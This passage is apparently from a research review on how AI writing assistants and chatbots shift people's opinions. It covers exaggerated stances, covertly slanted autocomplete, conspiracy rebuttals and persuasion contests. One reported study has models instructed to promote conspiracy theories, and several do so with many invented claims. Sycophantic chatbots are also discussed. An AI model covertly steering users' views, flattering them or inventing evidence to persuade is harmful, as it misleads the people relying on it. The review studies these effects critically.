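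The second remedy was to generate several AI paragraphs and choose among them. The researchers trained two models on the readers' ratings from the main experiment. One predicted how readers would perceive the stance of an AI paragraph, and the other predicted, from the bullet points alone, how they would perceive the stance of the writer's own paragraph. The system then picked the AI paragraph whose predicted extremity was closest to the extremity predicted for the writer's own.

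Extremity here means distance from 50, the middle of the scale. Suppose the system predicts that readers would place the writer's own paragraph at 70, which is 20 points from the middle. A candidate paragraph at 80 is 10 points too extreme, and one at 57 is 13 points too moderate. The system multiplies excess extremity by 0.688 and excess moderation by 0.448, because more writers had objected to seeming extreme than to seeming moderate. The resulting penalties are 6.9 and 5.8, so the system picks the candidate at 57, although 80 is closer to 70. The calculation also ignores which side of the middle a paragraph is on, so a candidate at 30 would match perfectly while arguing the opposite case, though a model working from the writer's own reasons is unlikely to produce one.

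This method cut the added extremity by 54.6%, to 3.4 points. But writers preferred the AI version to their own only 48.8% of the time, compared with 58.9% without the correction. The gains in apparent confidence and clarity, which writers liked, were also each about 27% smaller in the chosen paragraphs.

Röttger and colleagues attribute this to how readers form impressions. Paragraphs that seemed more extreme also tended to seem more confident (a correlation of 0.60) and clearer (0.52), and selecting for one quality changed the others roughly in line with these correlations. If so, a company that corrects the exaggeration risks making its product less popular, as might a company that trains its chatbot to disagree.

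Some of the drop in preference may also come from how the paragraphs were generated. The corrected system asked the model for several candidates at once, and these may have been worse than a single paragraph written in the normal way. Picking a candidate at random would show how large this effect is.

### Trust and persuasion

Two further experiments tested whether readers' impressions affected their behavior. Both used pairs of paragraphs, one by the writer and one that a model had written from bullet points. The researchers left out pairs in which the writer had preferred their own version, then took the 200 pairs with the largest differences in readers' ratings and the 200 with the smallest.

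In the first experiment, 802 readers received 20p for each of four paragraphs and decided how much to give to its author. The researchers told them that the author would receive triple that amount and could choose how much to return. In fact, every reader got back a fixed 1.5 times what they gave. Readers gave 1.56p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. The difference was 2.49p where the AI had changed readers' impressions most and 0.58p where it had changed them least.

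In the second experiment, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with proposals before and after reading a paragraph about each. On a 100-point scale, AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further towards the position in the text than the writers' own paragraphs did. Again, the advantage came from the pairs with large differences, where it was 2.87 points, and there was no detectable advantage in the other pairs.

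Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra trust and persuasion come specifically from distortion. But their measure of distortion averages the changes on all 20 scales, so making a paragraph clearer or more informative counts as much as misstating the writer's opinion. The pairs with the largest differences probably include many in which the writer's paragraph was thin, so the model could improve it a lot. Readers may have trusted and followed those AI versions because they were better written. To separate the explanations, the researchers would need pairs that differ in how extreme the writer seems but not in how clear or informative the text is.

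### Better expression or no checking

In 52.1% of the cases where Röttger's writers preferred the AI version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. These 1,477 cases were a third of the total. The writers may be right, because many people find it hard to put an opinion into words, and these writers rated their knowledge of the issues at a median of only 56 out of 100. A model might have supplied the argument they had been looking for. Shahid's participants gave a similar reason, saying that the suggestions they accepted captured their main points clearly.

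Yet when the model had received only the writers' ratings, and not the reasons they had just listed, writers still edited fewer than 30% of its paragraphs and preferred most of them to their own. The model had to invent every reason in these paragraphs. Writers may have agreed with those reasons, since popular arguments on healthcare or immigration are easy to guess. But a paragraph of invented reasons seems unlikely to express a writer's opinion better than the writer's own paragraph.

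Röttger and colleagues also compared readers' impressions of the writers, such as how confident they were, with the writers' own answers to the same questions. AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. This is the strongest evidence against simply accepting the writers' explanation, because a text that expresses someone's opinion better should give readers a more accurate impression of it. The explanation could still be true of some writers, since a paragraph can set out someone's arguments well while overstating how sure they are.

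The corrected paragraphs also suggest that writers were not choosing mainly for accuracy about their stance. Writers liked these paragraphs less, even though they were closer to the writers' own in how extreme they seemed. However, the correction also made the paragraphs less clear, which may have outweighed the gain in accuracy.

Writers do notice some of the changes AI makes to their text. Shahid's participants caught several distortions of opinions they cared about. In Abdulhai's experiment, heavy AI users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without AI rated theirs, yet they were about as satisfied with the result.

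Writers probably check whether they agree with each sentence rather than what impression the whole paragraph gives. Someone who supports a policy can agree with every sentence of an AI paragraph in favour of it, even if the paragraph drops a "perhaps" or leaves out a doubt. Some writers may also be persuaded by the model's arguments as they read, as people can be when writing suggestions favour one side.

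The technique that Tao and colleagues used with students would help show how closely writers read the model's text. Researchers could have the model add one reason that contradicts the writer's bullet points, then count how many writers take it out. They could also remove a "perhaps" from other paragraphs and count how many writers put it back, to test whether writers notice when a text makes them sound more certain than they are.

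## Writing suggestions that favour one side

Röttger's models reworded opinions that people had already given. Autocomplete, the grey text that email programs and word processors offer as a person types, appears earlier, while the writer may still be deciding what to say. When researchers made the suggestions favour one side of a question, people's opinions moved towards that side, even though autocomplete doesn't criticise writers or openly argue with them.

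### Is social media good for society?

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote unaided. The others were split into two groups with assistants based on GPT-3, one arguing that social media is good for society and the other that it is bad.

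Each time a writer paused, the program sent the text so far to the model with a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good (or bad). In early tests, the model's suggestions had tended to agree with writers who argued strongly for the opposite view, so the researchers repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. About 1.5 seconds into the pause, a suggestion began to appear letter by letter. The writer could accept it word by word, ask for another or keep typing.

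Another 500 people judged which side each sentence took. In the control group, 28% of sentences were favourable to social media and 38% were unfavourable. Jakesch and colleagues report that each assistant made people about twice as likely to argue for the side it favoured. These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are probably odds ratios. If so, the positive assistant raised the share of favourable sentences from 28% to about 44%, and the critical one raised the share of unfavourable sentences from 38% to about 55%.

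Writers accepted 11.5% of their sentences whole from the assistant and wrote about another 25% jointly with it, so the essays alone can't show that anyone's opinion changed. The survey that followed is better evidence. Of the people who had used the positive assistant, 45% said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The difference in average opinion was 0.22 standard deviations for the positive assistant and 0.19 for the critical one.

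The researchers waited until after the task to ask participants what they had thought before it, because people asked beforehand might have felt bound by their answers. Random assignment should have made the groups' actual earlier opinions much the same, but the earlier opinions they reported differed by 0.14 standard deviations. The assistants seem to have changed how people remembered their old views, or at least how they reported them.

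Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those whose views the assistant supported, and 30% of those whose views it contradicted, disagreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable. About 34% of the first group and 20% of the second said it had inspired or changed their thinking. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), "The process of co-writing doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded." Still, many of those who denied any influence may have been right, because a ten-point rise in the share who call social media good requires only one person in ten to change their answer.

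### Testing in schools, the death penalty and fracking

Naaman's group followed this up with two experiments on more contentious subjects. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, reports them in Science Advances (March 2026). Dolan (2026) describes the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

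In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group saw autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of testing, and a control group wrote unaided. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without autocomplete.

On a five-point scale, people given the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's side than the control group. That average includes everyone given the suggestions, even the roughly 30% who accepted none. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list.

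Dolan reports that opinions shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. This result is harder to interpret because they decided to accept nothing after seeing the suggestions. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same happened here, the people who accepted nothing started out further from the AI's side than the control group did, and the comparison understates how far they moved. But people who already favoured testing and had plenty of their own arguments may also have ignored the suggestions, which would exaggerate the shift.

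The second experiment is stronger on this point because the researchers had measured opinions weeks earlier. Its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example in which a participant typed "In my view" and the AI continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Opinions moved towards the AI's side among participants who received its suggestions, but not in the control group.

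About three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and most disagreed that the assistant had influenced them. The researchers measured only short-term effects, so the shift may fade within days. They also made their models more one-sided than ordinary autocomplete is likely to be, although people use autocomplete far more than once.

### Telling people about the slant

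In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it right afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had expected the warning to work because similar warnings have helped against misinformation.

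The study could still have missed a modest benefit from the warning or explanation. Its 1,097 participants formed at least four groups (no suggestions, suggestions alone, suggestions with a warning before, and suggestions with an explanation after), so an even split would put at most 275 people in each. If changes in opinion had a standard deviation of about one point, the margin of error on the difference between two such groups would be about 0.17 points. A warning that cut a half-point shift by a quarter would reduce it by only about 0.12 points.

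Warnings have made models that openly try to persuade less effective. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that telling people a model was politically biased made it 28% less persuasive with a heavy warning and 23% less with a light one. The model was arguing against misconceptions, so the warnings also made it worse at correcting mistakes. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also found that warnings helped people resist persuasion, in two experiments with 3,208 people.

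Warnings were less effective against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss conflicts from their own lives with a chatbot. A label saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it, but did not reliably change its effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict.

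Warnings may work best when people can identify a message to distrust. That may be harder with a flattering chatbot, which tells users what they already believed, and with autocomplete, which puts its arguments into the user's own essay. This is a guess based on separate experiments, and a proper test would attach the same warning to a chatbot and to autocomplete that make the same arguments. Williams-Ceci's team wonders whether warnings need to appear next to the suggestions as people write.

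### Good arguments, or the act of writing

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the psychological mechanism. Their results do make some explanations more plausible than others.

The suggestions may have shifted people's views because they contained good arguments. People who accepted none of the suggestions still saw those arguments, which would explain why their views shifted too. This explanation also fits Rathje's finding that chatbots affected how extreme people's views became when the chatbots supplied facts, but not when they only agreed or disagreed.

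However, the list was less effective than autocomplete, which suggests that the way the arguments reached people made a difference. Participants may have skimmed the list, whereas autocomplete showed them about a sentence at a time, where they were already looking. The people who read the list also wrote an essay afterwards, so this is not a comparison between reading and writing.

Jakesch and colleagues offer another reason to doubt that arguments explain the whole effect. Essays leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas persuasion should build gradually. This is weak evidence, because the first sentence may include text from the assistant and so is a poor measure of how convinced the writer was.

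People may also persuade themselves by writing. Psychologists have long known that people who argue for a position they don't hold tend to move towards it, an effect known as "saying is believing". Williams-Ceci lists three possible reasons:

- **Cognitive dissonance.** Someone who has praised standardised tests is uncomfortable with the mismatch between the essay and their opinion, and adjusts the opinion.
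- **Self-perception.** Someone with no firm view looks at what they wrote and concludes that they must be in favour.
- **Biased scanning.** Writing in favour of tests brings the arguments for them to mind, and these are still the easiest to recall when the survey begins.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such processes by interviewing 19 people who had just written about social media with a slanted assistant. The researchers played back each session to help participants recall what they had been thinking. Most accepted a suggestion if they broadly agreed with it. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another said the suggestions had made them think less about the benefits.

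These accounts fit biased scanning better than dissonance, which requires people to write something that conflicts with what they believe. Someone can believe both that social media keeps families in touch and that it spreads lies. If the assistant keeps bringing up the lies, that person may write a one-sided essay while still agreeing with every sentence.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, sorting the suggestions and essays into 20 topics. When people saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were 3.97 times as high. The odds that it appeared in the words they typed themselves were 1.65 times as high. A writer can therefore reject a suggestion and still write about its topic, which may be how the people who accepted nothing shifted.

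Some of this association comes from writers influencing the suggestions, because the model continued whatever they had already written. A person who began with bullying would get more suggestions about bullying. The comparison between randomly assigned groups doesn't have this problem, and people with the critical assistant still devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did.

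Two interviewees said that suggestions they disagreed with made them want to argue back. If writing persuades the writer, writing a rebuttal should strengthen the writer's original view, so an average shift towards the AI's view could hide some people who moved away from it. The researchers could check this by comparing how opinions changed among people who adopted the AI's points in their essays and among people who attacked them. The comparison would be only suggestive, because people who already firmly disagreed with the AI's view are the most likely to attack its points.

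Self-persuasion may also affect judgements of people. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) had 672 participants write about two applicants for a financial analyst job, Jennifer and John. When autocomplete described Jennifer with stereotypically male traits, such as being analytical and ambitious, participants rated her as more competent, chose her as leader and offered her a higher salary. They were also less willing to work with her. But participants may have treated the suggested words as information about Jennifer, so this experiment can't separate the effect of writing the words from the effect of reading them either.

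### What other people seem to think

A third possibility is that people take a suggestion as a sign of what others think, or of what an expert would say. The evidence is stronger for the expert explanation. In the 2023 experiment, 84% of people whose views the assistant supported said it was knowledgeable, and even among those it contradicted, only 15% said it was not. One person told Bhat and colleagues that they "started believing in it" because the sentences sounded like the work of someone who had researched the subject. That person eventually accepted suggestions without reading them to the end.

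Jakesch and colleagues presented the assistant as a tool, and participants' comments did not suggest that they felt pressure to agree with it. None of the reported measures shows whether the suggestions changed participants' idea of public opinion. A survey could ask them to estimate what share of the country agrees with each side. If those estimates moved as much as participants' own opinions, it would be more likely that the suggestions influenced people by changing what they thought others believed.

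It would take a different experiment to separate the effect of reading slanted suggestions from the effect of writing with them. One group could write with the suggestions while a second group watched recordings of those sessions without writing anything. If both groups' opinions shifted equally, reading the arguments would be enough to explain the shift. If the writers' opinions shifted more, writing must add to the effect.

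### Before the writer has taken a side

People can see autocomplete suggestions before they have chosen a position, whereas feedback on a finished claim comes after they have chosen one and put it into words. One person told Bhat and colleagues, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading." In the 2023 sessions, people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% faster than people without one, partly because they spent time reading and judging suggestions.

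The suggestions' early arrival can't fully explain their effect, because the list of arguments came even earlier and had less effect. Having already stated an opinion doesn't seem to protect people fully either, since participants in the second 2026 experiment had rated their views weeks before and those views still shifted. But rating a view on a survey commits people less than writing out their reasons, and some participants may have forgotten their answers after several weeks.

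No experiment seems to have varied when slanted suggestions arrive. The closest is *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), which varied access to an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4o. The 393 participants imagined sitting on a city council and decided whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water pollution case. They had seven documents of mixed reliability and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay justifying their decision. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and for citing and assessing sources. One-sidedness is the difference between the number of arguments for the offer and the number against it.

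| When the chatbot was available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | One-sidedness, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 3.79 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 3.34 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.42 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 4.41 |

With 10 minutes, people did better if they had the chatbot from the start. With 30 minutes, people who began alone scored higher, although no difference between any two groups was statistically significant. The extra time also helped people who began alone find about two more arguments per essay that the chatbot had not given them, but it made almost no difference to people who had the chatbot from the start.

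In a study by Zhi and colleagues, people who had a chatbot only at the end of the 30 minutes wrote less one-sided essays than people who never had it, but made about as many arguments. Eight of the 48 had argued only against the offer before they got the chatbot, and then added an average of about two arguments in its favour that the chatbot had also mentioned. But this chatbot gave both sides when asked, and a slanted one might have made some essays more one-sided. The study did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed.

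Naaman told Science News that he now writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help, so that he knows the original idea is his. Researchers could test whether this protects people's opinions by giving everyone the same slanted autocomplete, but having half of them write down their position and main reasons before it is switched on.

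## AI rebuttals of beliefs people have stated in their own words

Unlike slanted autocomplete, which shows people arguments while they are still deciding what to write, a rebuttal responds to a belief they have already stated and explained. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested rebuttals of conspiracy theories. Many psychologists had considered belief in these theories almost immune to evidence because it satisfies needs such as a sense of control. A conversation of about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, cut belief by about 20%. Older research on unwelcome evidence, such as Guess and Coppock's, had suggested that people would shift their beliefs toward the evidence, but by much less.

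### How the rebuttals worked

In the first of two experiments, 1,055 Americans rated their belief in 15 well-known conspiracy theories. After an unrelated task, they described in their own words a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. The model condensed each description into a short statement, which the person rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).

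The researchers kept the 72% of participants who described a real conspiracy theory, rated it at 50 or above and got an accurate summary. They randomly assigned 60% of these people to a rebuttal and the other 40% to a chat with the model about a neutral topic. For the rebuttal, the model received the person's description and rating, and was told to persuade them in simple language that the theory was unsupported. The description was the opening message, so the model could answer the person's own evidence from its first reply. After three rounds, participants rated the same summary again. Participants knew throughout that they were talking to an AI.

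Everyone started in the upper half of the scale, so ratings could have fallen through regression to the mean alone, but they fell by only 1% after the neutral chats.

### How far belief fell

The rebuttal lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the neutral chat did. The percentages that Costello and colleagues report imply that average belief fell from the low 80s to the mid-60s. After the rebuttal, 27.4% of people rated their theory below 50, meaning they thought it more likely false than true, compared with 2.4% after the neutral chat. Nearly three quarters of the rebuttal group still rated their theory 50 or higher, though many were less sure of it.

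The second experiment had 2,286 participants and left out the list of 15 theories, in case it had suggested beliefs to people. The difference was 12.3 points, and 11.0 in a further sample of less attentive survey-takers. Among people who considered the theory extremely important to their view of the world, the effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, but still statistically significant.

Rebutting one theory also slightly weakened belief in others. In the first experiment, average belief in the 15 listed theories fell by about 3 points after the rebuttal and rose by 1.6 points after the neutral chat.

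The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months. Belief in the rebutted theory had not significantly recovered, and the data rule out an average recovery of more than about 2.3 points by two months. About 14% of people did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original beliefs, the rebuttal would still have lowered belief by 12.7 points.

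A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and the rest as misleading, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

These figures come from the original analysis, which contained mistakes. In June 2026, the journal Science issued a formal warning about the paper. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, followed in September, with 2,094 believers instead of 2,190. Its abstract still gives a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students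 had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own, which is more reassuring than a reanalysis of the same data.

### Facts, messengers and tailoring

Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier debunking attempts had failed because they were generic, whereas a model can generate rebuttals to the specific evidence a person relies on. Later research supports the importance of evidence more clearly than that of tailoring rebuttals to the person.

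In *Just the facts* (2025), the same three researchers tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people. Most versions still reduced belief, and the researchers have since cited the experiment as evidence that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying relevant facts. Rathje also found that facts mattered more than validation.

Who makes the arguments seems to matter less. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment by Boissin and others with 955 people, found that the arguments worked as well coming from a human, according to ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*.

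Rebuttals also weaken beliefs tied to prejudice. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue with Americans who endorsed such a theory. According to Rand's summary, *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*, the study had 1,224 participants, and belief fell substantially compared with two control groups. Participants who had viewed Jews unfavourably also came to view them more favourably.

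Tailoring did not help in the most direct test. For *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 argued against Americans' views on immigration or on politics in the classroom. It used one of four methods:

- a single generic message
- a single message adapted to the person's characteristics and opinions
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly
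- a six-turn motivational interview, a technique from therapy in which questions lead people to find their own reasons to change

The first three methods had similar effects, and the motivational interview was often the weakest, although the researchers had expected each method to work better than the one before. Significant shifts were about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. With over 1,800 people per topic, the experiments would probably have detected differences between methods of about two points.

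However, Argyle's model tailored its messages to survey answers, while Costello's responded to evidence that people had just written down. Someone who doubts the moon landings because the flag seems to wave needs an explanation of the flag, and knowing the person's age and party would not help the model give one.

Evidence also conflicts on whether a conversation persuades better than a single message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and others found that talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a message it had written, and 52% more with GPT-4.5. Conversations shifted opinions by about 10 points, instead of 7 for messages. Argyle's participants talked for a few minutes at most, which may have been too short for the extra turns to help.

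### Chatbots against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy before and after exchanging text messages with a persuader. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

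| Persuader | Shift towards the persuader's side, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 12.9 points |

During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards. Their results also improved, but that could easily be due to chance.

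The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Group averages smooth out most differences between people, so this figure doesn't show that counting claims would predict how much a particular person changes their mind. The researchers also didn't vary the number of claims separately from the length and speed of the messages. Short, slow messages may persuade less partly because readers have time to think of objections.

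Participants were bad at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

If readers can't tell true claims from false ones, a model should be able to strengthen a false belief as easily as weaken it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against it and, in most versions, allowed it to invent evidence.

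| Model | Belief after it argued for the theory | Belief after it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

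Most of the models could raise or lower people's belief in the theory. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory even when instructed to promote it, so belief fell by 14 points.

Telling GPT-4o to be truthful made it about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, partly because it argued against the theory or otherwise failed to promote it in about 15% of conversations. Even when it did promote the theory as instructed, it was less persuasive than it had been without the instruction to be truthful. It could still mislead with true statements, for example by leaving out context. In the table, Claude made far fewer false claims than Gemini and strengthened belief at least as much, which suggests that making more false claims doesn't necessarily make a model more persuasive.

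The unrestricted GPT-4o produced large shifts towards the truth more often than away from it. When it argued against people's theory, 16% moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for it. After learning that the AI had probably misled them, participants talked to a second chatbot that rebutted the false claims, and their belief ended 5.8 points below where it had started. The rebuttal may not explain the whole drop, since learning that they had probably been misled gave participants good reason to distrust everything they were told.

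The experiment means that being persuaded by an AI's objection is not good evidence that the objection is right. The believers in the 2024 study moved towards the truth because the researchers chose which side the model argued.

### With and without instructions to persuade

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that instructing a model to argue for one side sharply increased its influence on people's opinions, while an ordinary informational conversation had no detectable effect. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that models from four companies were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

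### How long the effects last

Political opinions moved back toward their starting point much more than conspiracy beliefs did. In the 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and others, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

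The longer gap explains some of the difference from Costello's result, but not why more than half of the change in political opinions had faded after one month, while the drop in conspiracy beliefs was still there after two. The kind of belief may matter. Someone who learns why the flag on the moon seemed to wave can remember the explanation and may not hear the claim again for months, whereas someone who changes their mind about immigration keeps hearing arguments from politicians and friends. This is only a guess, because the experiments also used different models, countries and questions.

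### Asking questions instead of arguing

A chatbot can also get people to examine a belief without giving them arguments. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this before group discussions of three US policies, including work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The 1,173 participants first rated their agreement with one policy on a seven-point scale. Some then spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them to explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent might reason. The chatbot was told to stay neutral. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, and a third group watched an unrelated video. Everyone then joined a three-person text discussion.

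| | Chatbot's questions | Written questions | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between for, neutral and against before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average change before the discussion | 0.42 points | 0.30 points | 0.24 points |
| Average change over the whole session | 0.73 points | 0.76 points | 0.79 points |

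The chatbot's questions led more people to reconsider early, but by the end, opinions had moved just as far in the other groups. Li and colleagues suggest that the questions made people rehearse part of the discussion in their heads. They also take the equal overall change as a sign that the chatbot did not steer anyone. That is reasonable, especially since the direction of change did not differ either. However, everyone who answered the chatbot's questions had a discussion afterwards, which could have hidden any earlier influence from the chatbot.

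More than one in six people in the video group changed their rating after watching a video unrelated to the policy, so the chatbot probably caused fewer than half of the early changes in the chatbot group.

Before the discussion, people who had answered written questions on their own held slightly more extreme opinions than the video group. The evidence is weak (p = .041, with many outcomes tested), but it fits the idea that people persuade themselves by writing down their reasons. The chatbot's questions did not clearly have this effect.

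Questioning did improve the discussions. About 62% of the groups that had talked to the chatbot scored higher than the median video group for discussion quality, which included justifying opinions and respecting counterarguments. The language model Gemma 4 both asked the questions and scored the discussions, so its scores might have been biased towards habits its questions had encouraged. However, checks against another model and human raters supported the scores.

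Both this experiment and Argyle's motivational interviews suggest that questions alone change opinions less than arguments do. In Hackenburg's study, the human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts. But a writer may not want their opinion changed, and questions can help them find a weak point in their own case without pushing them towards the other side.

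### Answers that please the researchers

After hearing for eight minutes why a theory is false, someone may lower their belief rating out of politeness or because they have guessed the study's purpose. Researchers call this a demand effect, and it could explain part of any shift measured right after a conversation.

The two-month follow-up makes politeness a less likely explanation for the fall in conspiracy beliefs, though people may have remembered their first answers and repeated them. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that when effects last for months, it is hard to explain them as people telling researchers what they want to hear. That argument applies only to the roughly one seventh of the effect that survived. The rest may have faded because people forgot the arguments, or because some people had never been convinced.

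Demand effects are a less plausible explanation for the AI's lead over the debaters. Participants answered the same questions whether they faced the AI or a debater, and the debaters were also plainly trying to change their minds, so any wish to please should have raised both sets of ratings.

Behaviour that costs money is a stricter test than a rating. In another of Hackenburg's experiments, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers by 7p. People could still have given a few pence out of politeness. When they received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

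### What people write afterwards

Participants in Costello's 2024 study wrote out a claim they believed and their evidence for it, then received objections, much as writers do when they ask for feedback. But they did not revise what they had written. Their average belief rating fell from the low 80s to the mid-60s on a 100-point scale. A writer whose belief fell that much might add "probably", drop one piece of evidence or change nothing. Only about a quarter of participants ended below the midpoint, so few would have had reason to reverse their claim.

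Actions are also hard to predict from attitudes. Hackenburg and colleagues report that *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), their earlier research on petitions and donations, found that effects on attitudes and behaviour could be uncorrelated. Conversations packed with information, which change attitudes most, were less effective at getting people to act.

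The last of the 2026 conspiracy experiments comes closest to testing revision. Its 1,272 participants imagined writing a public social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. After the chatbot had argued for or against the theory, they wrote a second post that reflected their current view. Five language models scored each post from 0 (against the theory) to 100 (for it), without information about which side the chatbot had taken. Their scores agreed fairly well with one researcher's (a correlation of 0.77).

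When the chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. Arguing for the theory had much less effect on posts, even with models that strongly increased belief. The share who would post in support rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, but neither increase was quite statistically significant. Gemini produced no clear change.

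Costello and colleagues report in one place that arguing against a theory changed posts about three times as much as arguing for it, and in another that it changed them 28 times as much. The larger figure includes all the conversations in which GPT-5.2 and other models did not promote the theory as instructed. The smaller figure covers only conversations in which the models followed instructions, so it better reflects how people respond to the arguments themselves.

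The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, since spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. They also argue that demand effects can't explain the results, because a wish to please them would have affected beliefs and posts equally. But participants may have felt free to say in a survey that a conspiracy theory now seemed more plausible, while assuming the researchers would disapprove if they spread it.

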